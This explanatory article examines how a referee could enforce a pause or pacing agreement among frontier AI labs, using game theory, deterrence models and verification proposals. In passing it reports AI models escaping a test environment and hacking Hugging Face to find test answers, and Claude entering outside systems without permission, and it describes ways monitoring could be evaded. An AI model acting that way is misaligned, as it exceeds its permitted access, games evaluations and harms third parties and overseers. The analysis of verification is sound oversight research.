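# Who could enforce a pause on competing AI labs, and why rivals doubt the referee

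## What would a referee of an AI pause have to do?

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to a defined part of the work, usually the training of models above a set level. It would bind the frontier labs, the few companies with models at or near the highest current ability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and their closest Chinese competitors. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies said that AI was advancing too fast and that the industry should slow down together. But a promise to slow down if others do means little unless somebody can check whether the others have slowed down. A referee would be an outside body that does this checking and settles the disputes that follow. No body yet does this for the whole industry.

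### How the labs came to ask for one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause but named nobody to verify it, and no lab stopped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, so using a pause to study their alignment (whether they do what their makers intend) would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria.

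Anthropic raised the subject again in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company's Anthropic Institute. They reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase, and took this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. They wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that a lab stopping alone would change who was in front and accomplish much less.

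An incident in July frightened people inside the labs. Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

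A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, those 1,200 employees published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself.

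On September 12 Amodei published a three-step plan. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Within an hour Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter but stayed out of that summer's appeals, wrote that "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed ninety minutes later, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind added that evening that the details needed work. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would take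 in outside evaluators too, and that it need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

The reception in Washington was cooler. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause days before Amodei's essay: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that remark alongside the pleas of the labs' own researchers.

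Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, compared the situation to a sports match in 华尔街见闻's *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* (roughly, "The referee doesn't want to whistle a time-out for Amodei"). The players want a stoppage, Liu writes, but the organiser thinks they are not scoring efficiently enough. Liu does not name the organiser, but it is probably the US government, since a closing remark mentions the White House's fear of losing its supremacy. The comparison is a good one because the body with the most obvious power to enforce a pause also has a stake in the outcome of the competition.

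### Why a lab that wants a slowdown may still race

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose once between pausing and racing, and each gets an invented number of points for the outcome. A lab gets four points if it races while its rival pauses, because it takes the lead. It gets three if both pause, which leaves their ranking unchanged and gives both time for safety work. It gets one if both race, with all the risks of a race, and zero if it pauses while its rival races and pulls ahead.

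| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A therefore does one point better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the labs' position in the summer of 2026. Both labs may be sincere when they say they want a slowdown, since each prefers 3 to 1.

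The 4 is open to question, though. A lab that fears losing control of its own models might value a solo lead at only 2, because racing alone still carries that risk. A's best response to a pause is then to pause, for 3 rather than 2, while its best response to a race is still to race. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Pausing is better only if q is above one half, so even a lab that doesn't want to cheat will race if it thinks its rival probably will.

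In Favaro and Clark's essay, Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably do so fits a solo lead worth 2, while the warning that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" fits one worth 4. The powers a referee needs depend on which value is right. If the lead is worth 2, the referee only has to report truthfully what each lab is doing, since that report raises q. If the lead is worth 4, honest reports alone don't change A's choice, because A prefers racing even when it is certain that B has stopped. The referee must then penalize racing by more than the one point it gains. A certain penalty of 2 would be enough, because it lowers the payoff from racing against a paused rival from 4 to 2 and makes pausing the better choice whatever B does. Since no lab can see how much a rival values the lead, a cautious designer would plan for a value of 4.

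In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) disputes that the lab that stops first must end up with zero, and defends a conditional pause by one lab. The lab stops its capability research on terms that suit its own teams, moves people to alignment and product work, and resumes training if no other lab joins. This way the lab is delayed rather than left behind for good, and rivals have something to respond to. But a referee is still needed to establish whether the others have stopped, and Irving observes that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which a conditional promise would require them to do.

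### A pause is not the same as pacing

Most lab leaders now avoid the word "pause" and speak of pacing, which means limiting how fast abilities advance without stopping development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called pacing the "more anodyne term". As Amodei defines it, training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

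By November Amodei had taken a firmer position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the same essay he asks for slower development and outlines five principles for legislation to achieve it. His rejection of a pause seems hard to reconcile with the June offer from Anthropic's own institute to slow down or temporarily pause if others did. Perhaps he means only that a general halt is infeasible, and a short, verified stop would still be acceptable. A rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's word would want him to clarify this.

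Pacing AI development, rather than pausing it, may be easier for labs to agree to but harder for a referee to enforce. Under a pause, the referee has to check whether any training run above the limit is under way. Pacing requires a measure of ability, a starting point and a permitted rate of change, and the labs have yet to agree on these. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared thresholds before going further. One measure would be perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. The proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and how a lab would pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post.

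### The pauses OpenAI called on itself

One company, OpenAI, partly paused frontier training twice in 2026. It announced the first pause on August 18. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

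The second pause was broader. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards that now apply. Training resumed behind stronger barriers, which OpenAI had used its own strongest models to attack, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains.

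These were real stops, and OpenAI says they were costly. But OpenAI decided when to stop, which work had to stop, and when its new safeguards were good enough to start again. Its rivals had no say in any of that and no agreed way to confirm it.

### Five tasks

Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". They also want each lab to be able to verify that the others have stopped. A referee would therefore have to declare the trigger, monitor the labs, judge disputes and lift the pause. It would also have to impose consequences, because a verdict without them would not change the 4 in the payoff table.

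A trigger is the event or test result that starts a pause, and in August 2026 each lab was using its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that while OpenAI was halting work, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it had no need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but under a common rule someone else would have to make that judgment. Even a written threshold doesn't settle the matter if the company applies it to itself. OpenAI had pledged to halt development at its "critical" tier until it could build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July incident might have crossed that line, but by late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, and by August it was rewriting the document that set the threshold.

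Monitoring means gathering evidence that the forbidden work has stopped while the permitted work goes on. A complete shutdown would be simple to check, but in August OpenAI had one large run on hold, smaller runs continuing and many workloads waiting to move to more secure systems. An outsider would have had to tell these apart. Favaro and Clark add that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the inputs are general-purpose. The volume of material is also a problem. After Claude entered real outside systems without permission during security tests, Anthropic widened its search from more than 100,000 logs to nearly 500 million records of runs, according to Liu.

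Even honest labs would have disputes. When OpenAI began moving halted work to its new environments, it put safety and alignment research first. A competitor could fairly object that alignment research on a frontier model may also make the model more useful, and so count as development. Under pacing, labs would argue about Amodei's word "adequate", including whom the time must be adequate for and what it should be measured against. The referee needs a quick procedure for such cases, because a ruling made after the contested model is finished would come too late to protect anyone.

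The main consequence labs face at present is embarrassment. Sacks's dare threatened their reputations, a weak penalty when the prize is the lead in AI. By the table's criteria, the sanction has to outweigh the advantage gained from a breach, whether that sanction is a fine, a lost licence, a blocked release or the loss of access to compute, the specialised chips and processing power on which models run. A referee that could not impose such sanctions itself would need someone else to act on its findings.

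A referee would also have to decide when to lift the pause, which may be harder than it looks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 in the middle of the company's second stop, argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A referee could turn that into a test for restarting, but labs would pass it at different times. Letting each lab restart when it passes would leave the slowest paused while its rivals train, and making them all wait for the slowest would hold back labs that had already passed. Safety tests aside, Amodei argues that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and he expects Chinese projects that haven't slowed to pull ahead after that. The referee might therefore have to end a pause before the safety work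 is done, and a lab that expects this has a reason to quietly keep some training going.

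## When would a lab keep to a pause it could secretly break?

In the two-lab game, a guaranteed penalty of 2 points was enough to make pausing the better choice. No real referee could guarantee a penalty, because it would miss some secret training runs, and it would sometimes rule against a lab that had done nothing wrong. A lab deciding whether to cheat therefore has to compare its risk of punishment if it cheats with its risk if it doesn't.

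Let g be what the lab gains by cheating and L what a guilty finding costs it. Let p be the probability that the referee finds the lab guilty if it cheats, and q the probability of a guilty finding if it complies. On average, cheating is worth g − pL and complying is worth −qL. The lab complies when −qL is at least g − pL, which rearranges to:

(p − q)L ≥ g

Suppose the gain from cheating, g, is 10 and the penalty, L, is 40, again in invented points. The referee catches a cheating lab with probability p = 0.6 and wrongly punishes a compliant one with probability q = 0.1. Cheating is worth 10 − 24 = −14 and complying is worth −4, so the lab complies. If q rises to 0.4, complying is worth −16 and the lab cheats, even though the penalty and the chance of catching a cheat haven't changed. The lab would also cheat if q stayed at 0.1 and p fell to 0.3. In both cases p − q is 0.2, so cheating adds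 only 0.2 × 40 = 8 to the expected penalty, which is less than the gain of 10. A rise in the risk of unfair findings therefore weakens deterrence as much as an equal fall in the chance of detection.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, derive the same inequality for ordinary crime, crediting a 1986 paper by Png, and test it on students in Milan. Each of 48 students could take €10 from another, at the risk of a €10 fine. When every thief was fined and nobody else was, 29% stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief was fined but so were half the honest students, 87% stole. Frontier labs differ from students with €10 at stake, but the inequality assumes only that people weigh gains against losses, which a lab probably does more than a student.

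With q at 0.4, raising the penalty L to 50 would restore compliance, since 0.2 × 50 = 10. But an honest lab would then expect to lose qL, or 20 points, to false findings, and it would join only if the pause were worth more to it than that. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, found a similar preference when they fined people who held back from a common fund. Wrongful fines and missed fines reduced contributions equally, but participants would pay more to prevent the wrongful ones, a difference explained entirely by the money at stake.

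Some false findings do less damage than others. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, distinguishes mistakes about who did something from mistakes about what someone did. Lab A risks being blamed for somebody else's hidden training run whether or not it cheats, so this risk raises p and q equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The harmful error is misjudging A's own conduct, for instance by mistaking a permitted alignment run for a forbidden one. Even then, Lando notes, people who can choose how far to comply may respond to unreliable measurement by staying well inside the rule. A lab could do this under a numerical training limit, though it would have to give up some permitted work.

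### Suspicion of bias is enough

Suppose lab A believes that the referee is lenient with lab B and has only a 0.2 probability of catching it if it cheats. By A's estimate, B would then gain 10 from cheating and face an expected penalty of only 8, even if the referee never accuses B falsely, so A concludes that B will cheat. A's worst outcome is to pause while B races, which gives A reason to leave the agreement. But the true probability may be 0.6 for both labs, and B may be complying. If B learns what A thinks, B has reason to leave as well.

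Clean reports do little to correct A's belief. With q at 0.1, a fair referee watching an honest B would report nothing wrong 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a soft referee watching a cheating B. If A starts at even odds between the two, one clean report raises the probability it gives to a fair referee and an honest B from 50% to about 53%.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer a mutual slowdown but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from that remark and model two firms that would each stop if the other did. Each suspects that its rival may be one that would never stop. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm would want to change alone). At middling trust they may stop at once or race to the end, and at high trust endless racing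 between two sensible firms becomes very unlikely. Faster detection can backfire in the middle range. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait and stop second, but if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

A suspicion of bias can also grow once rulings begin. In *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025) model two parties who can leave an agreement at any time. The system for settling their disputes favours one of them, but neither knows which. Suppose the two are otherwise alike, and a favourable agreement is worth three times as much as none. Each then stays as long as it sees at least a one in three chance of being the favoured party. The first ruling reveals which party is favoured, and the other leaves. Their real-world example is the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body,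 which the United States disabled in 2019 after repeated rulings against its use of protective tariffs. They find that slow judgments can make a useful agreement last longer, because the parties remain unsure which of them is favoured. A referee of an AI pause couldn't delay its rulings in this way, since they have to be quick.

### What cheating is worth

The gain g depends on how much the winner takes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates this using a calibrated example of three rival labs. The labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Impatience and each lab's neglect of the risk it imposes on the others explain only a small part of that speed, so the commercial prize for arriving first has to explain the rest.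 Gan sets the strength of the prize so that the labs do race, so the example shows how large g must be if they race for these reasons, but it isn't independent evidence that they do.

Concealment adds to g. Labs usually have stronger models in-house than they have released, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that a longer lag before rivals see a new ability lets a cheating lab build a bigger lead before anyone responds. A high enough risk of disaster has the opposite effect in their model, because racing at full speed stops being an equilibrium and labs can sustain a slowdown without outside enforcement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests choosing the version of an agreement under which defecting first adds least to a lab's chance of winning the race.

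### Why the condition gets harder to meet

Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a pause that works on its first day may not work two years later. The paper models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is its uptake of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap between them each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up.

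If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart its own work before the follower catches up. The time it has to do this, its response window, shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity every year. On those assumptions, a secret programme needs 12 months to catch up if it starts on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

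In Gan's payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. In the inequality, g is then 0.7, L is 2.2 and q is zero, so the chance of detecting a cheat within the window must be at least 32%. If monitoring produces an average of m findings per month, the chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). As the window shrinks, monitoring has to speed up, with a higher m, to keep that chance at 32%.

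Each country pays 27m for monitoring, which comes to about 0.86 at the start and 1.46 by month 18. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5. The cost reaches that limit at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter a cheat, but neither country would think the agreement worth the cost.

A 32% chance of detection also means that 68% of secret advances would go undetected. The pause holds in the example because nobody thinks a secret advance is worth attempting, so it might fail if one government values winning more than Gan assumes.

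### How far to trust the 18.9 months

The example assumes a 36-month pause, an immediate restart after a finding, and a fixed 12-month window for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. Gan presents the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations and has no evidence for them. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fits the diffusion rate to them. The lag at least looks reasonable, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Gan's checks change one assumption at a time.

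| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would take 60% of control in an open race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| Equal rivals, for whom a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
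| Follower six months behind, with the leader's compute | Never starts |
| Both sides verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

The date is a poor forecast. Under all these changes, though, any window that exists still shrinks as compute grows. An agreement that also froze the stock of chips would stop it from shrinking.

For labs, the rows about closely matched rivals probably matter most. The leading American labs are likely to be more closely matched than Gan's two countries, and they have less time to respond to a secret run. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. A pause between such rivals could begin only if monitoring were much cheaper, for instance at half the cost Gan assumes.

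Gan makes two further assumptions. The first, that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss, increases the apparent threat to the agreement. In the same calibration, a leader that waits out all 36 months still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, so a secret advance is dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. The second assumption, that every finding is true, favours the agreement, but rival labs doubt it. Suppose instead that a country keeping to the pause runs a 10% risk of a false finding that ends it. Complying is then worth 2.35 rather than 2.5, so deterrence needs a 39% chance of detection, while each side will pay for less monitoring. The shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to about 9.8, and on Gan's catch-up times the pause would fail at around month 8. This rough arithmetic on Gan's numbers suggests that a modest error rate could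 halve the life of an agreement.

### Who would punish a leading lab?

So far we have assumed that somebody reliably imposes L. Fred Iklé, at the RAND Corporation, questioned that assumption in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects the gain to outweigh the consequences. He examined four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the balance, and measures that go further. Four decades later, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) called what happens after detection the fundamental question of arms control compliance.

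Opinion is the weakest of these for AI. Finke expects that great powers that cannot halt each other's AI would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a country that needs to trade with others, and Finke doubts that a country with advanced AI would need to. A lab that had gained a decisive lead through a secret run might care just as little about its rivals' opinion.

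Rivals could restore the balance by restarting their own training. In the two-lab game this would cut the payoff from a successful cheat from 4 points to 1. L would then be 3 and the gain from cheating 1, so a one in three chance of detection would be enough if there were no false findings. But restarting is also dangerous for the lab that does it. In Gan's main example the injured country gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is believable. Those payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe when both race. In the scenario underlying the model the chance is 80%, and the leader would rather wait than restart in response to a cheat. No amount of monitoring can then deter cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the pause is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A lab that has told the public that racing may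 end in catastrophe will find it hard to make a believable threat to race.

The agreement also fails when Gan assumes a lower risk. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that it fails almost at once. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it only to month 5.3.

Whatever the limits of its legal powers, a government could punish a lab without joining the race, but it may not want to. Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not stop, which is also a reason to spare an American lab that has cheated its way into the lead. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, contains no penalties and no limit on speed, as Gan points out. If a lab thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will impose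 the penalty of 40, it will count the penalty as 20. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, that exactly offsets the 10 points the lab stands to gain by cheating, so any further doubt would lead it to cheat.

The penalty also has to arrive in time, because a lab might accept a fine that comes after its new model is running as the price of its lead. At month 12 of the pause in Gan's example, a secret programme needs 8.6 months to catch up, so a referee that took ten months to prove the breach would be too late. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which separated collecting information from judging how much a breach mattered and from having countermeasures ready. An AI referee would need to do all three before the secret programme caught up. In the same example, each month spent preparing to restart shortens the life of the agreement by about four months.

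Labs could avoid the delay by arranging the penalty beforehand. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. This would punish a violation quickly, without requiring any lab to race. But a false finding would stop an innocent lab just as quickly, possibly before it could appeal, so a lab that already distrusts the referee has good reason not to hand over a key.

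## What can a referee observe?

A referee's chance of catching a cheat, p, and its risk of wrongly accusing an honest lab, q, both depend on the evidence it can collect. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that a referee has to confirm: the lab did the work it declared, that work kept to the rules, the lab's known data centres did no other large-scale work, and the lab has no hidden ones. A lab that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so the system is about as strong as that check.

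Their study drew on 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and AI policy, and proposes six layers of evidence. One layer uses security features that manufacturers build into AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips: taps on network cables, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

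If each of the six layers independently had a one in five chance of catching a cheat, together they would catch it 74% of the time. If each also wrongly accused an honest lab 2% of the time, the lab's overall risk of a false accusation would be about 11%. At those combined rates, the lab in the earlier example would still comply. But the layers wouldn't be independent if one organisation ran them all, because a rival that distrusted the organisation would doubt every layer for the same reason.

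### Finding the chips

A referee can most easily establish that a large data centre exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite images reliably reveal sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because sites of that size need distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose classifier found every larger site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

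Sales records help a referee learn who owns AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones.

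*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a register of chips and physical counts at declared data centres could be ready in under a year, given enough political will. Chips that report their own location would take two to four years. These checks show only where the chips are and who owns them, so they expose few secrets but can't show whether a lab is keeping to a pause.

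### Telling training from serving

A chip can train a model or run a finished one for users, which a pause on training would normally still allow. The two uses draw power in different patterns, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to tell them apart. An inspector would look at the code while the lab ran its approved work and record the chips' power use as a baseline. The referee would then compare new readings with that baseline, and would need to see code again only if the approved work changed.

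Kimpson tested a version of this on a single Nvidia H200 chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). A sensor clamped to the power supply measured the current, and software that had learned only the permitted work flagged anything different. It caught all 188 bouts of training hidden among the serving, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is impressive for a method that reads no code. But Kimpson used a very small model and did not test the method against an operator who adjusts to the detector. If the baseline of permitted work were corrupted, the monitor could also miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

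The false alarms matter more at scale. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 had a sensor with the same error rate, the referee would get about 1,100 alarms an hour from honest work. It would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once. It could still spot a training run on thousands of chips, but might miss one on a handful. Reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI halted in August, would probably also be harder to recognise, because the model spends much of it generating attempts at tasks, which resembles serving users.

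Measuring a whole data centre from outside would be less intrusive than fitting a sensor to each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores this using simulated power data because real data were not available, so we don't yet know how well it would work on a real site.

### Checking the lab's records

Power readings can't show which model is running or what data went into it. For that, the referee needs the lab's records of its computing jobs and a way to check them. It could pick pieces of recorded work at random, rerun them on a separate cluster, and see whether the results match. This could confirm almost anything about a declared training run, including the model's design and training data. But the lab would have to put its most valuable secrets, its code and model weights (the trained parameters), on that cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides guard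 the cluster, with the lab controlling what information leaves the building and the referee supplying and securing the machines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is one to five years away.

A lab could leave work out of its records, and re-running the recorded work wouldn't reveal the omission. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check for this. A device on the network cables captures all traffic in and out of a data centre and stores a dated fingerprint of it, a short code that anyone with the data can compute but nobody can turn back into the data. If the referee later asks about some of the traffic, the lab has to produce declared work that matches the fingerprint. The lab can't change its account of the traffic afterwards, and the referee sees the contents of only the samples it asks about.

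Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that putting such taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's upfront cost. The connections inside carry far more data and are harder to tap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes combining taps with re-running in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. In this design, some devices collect the evidence and separate machines with no outside connection evaluate it. It doesn't need a chip that both sides have to trust.

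None of this verification technology is ready for a frontier lab, so a pause agreed this winter would have to rely on something else. In the summer of 2026, the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to break such systems and publishes its results, including the failures. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists several components as "not on track", among them the security of the machines that re-run work, and notes that nobody has started trying to break the re-running method. The company wants key components to withstand such attacks within 18 months.

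### Asking staff and sending in inspectors

People are the most readily available source of evidence. A whistleblower or an interview can in principle reveal any kind of violation, and Scher and Thiergart think that programmes for both could start within a year. A large secret project has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Whistleblowing and interviews are weakest against a small, loyal group, and such groups can achieve more as AI takes over the work. Interviews may also expose trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues would limit them to agreed questions.

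Inspectors inside the lab would see more than any sensor. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work on site at frontier labs in each other's countries. They could read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. Most AI companies already keep extensive logs, so the article argues that the system needs no new technology. AI tools could search the logs for suspicious work and pass it to a human inspector.

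Inspection on this scale would expose nearly everything a lab knows. The article argues that the lab would lose little, because governments could steal those secrets anyway. That may be true between the United States and China, but it is less reassuring to a lab that mainly worries about a competitor in its own country. Such a competitor has no intelligence service to steal the lab's code, but would want to see it.

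### Chips that enforce the pause themselves

Some proposals would build enforcement into the hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call the result a "Compute Pause Button". Parts of it would need a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which is a supervising processor sealed in a tamper-proof box with each AI chip. These devices were not yet available when the paper was written.

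| Proposal | What it would do | Estimated time to develop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute caps | Stop a chip after a set amount of calculation | Several years | Needs the sealed supervising processor |
| Offline licensing | Stop a chip unless an outside authority renews its licence | Within a year, using firmware | Weak protection against tampering |
| Limits on linking chips | Keep chips in groups too poorly connected to train a large model together | Under a year | Newer training methods need much less connection |
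| Model locking | Encrypt a trained model so that it can leave the lab only with an outside body's approval | One to five years | The lab can still use the model internally |

Most of the estimates come from papers published in 2024. Offline licensing would work much like the keys Finke describes, and it carries the same risk for an honest lab. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

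They also have doubts about the chips. One hardware expert told them that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making a chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Why research is harder to check than training

A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for months, but the research that improves the next run can need far fewer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips, the study found, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones,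 so a lab trying to advance the frontier eventually has to test them on more chips, where a referee is more likely to notice.

Some discoveries are small enough for researchers to carry in their heads and explain in a conversation, and these won't appear in a chip register. Scher points out that research is difficult enough that most people write things down, so inspectors can look for records. They would also have a limited number of people to watch, probably tens of thousands. Scher guesses that if governments made the research illegal, worldwide effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

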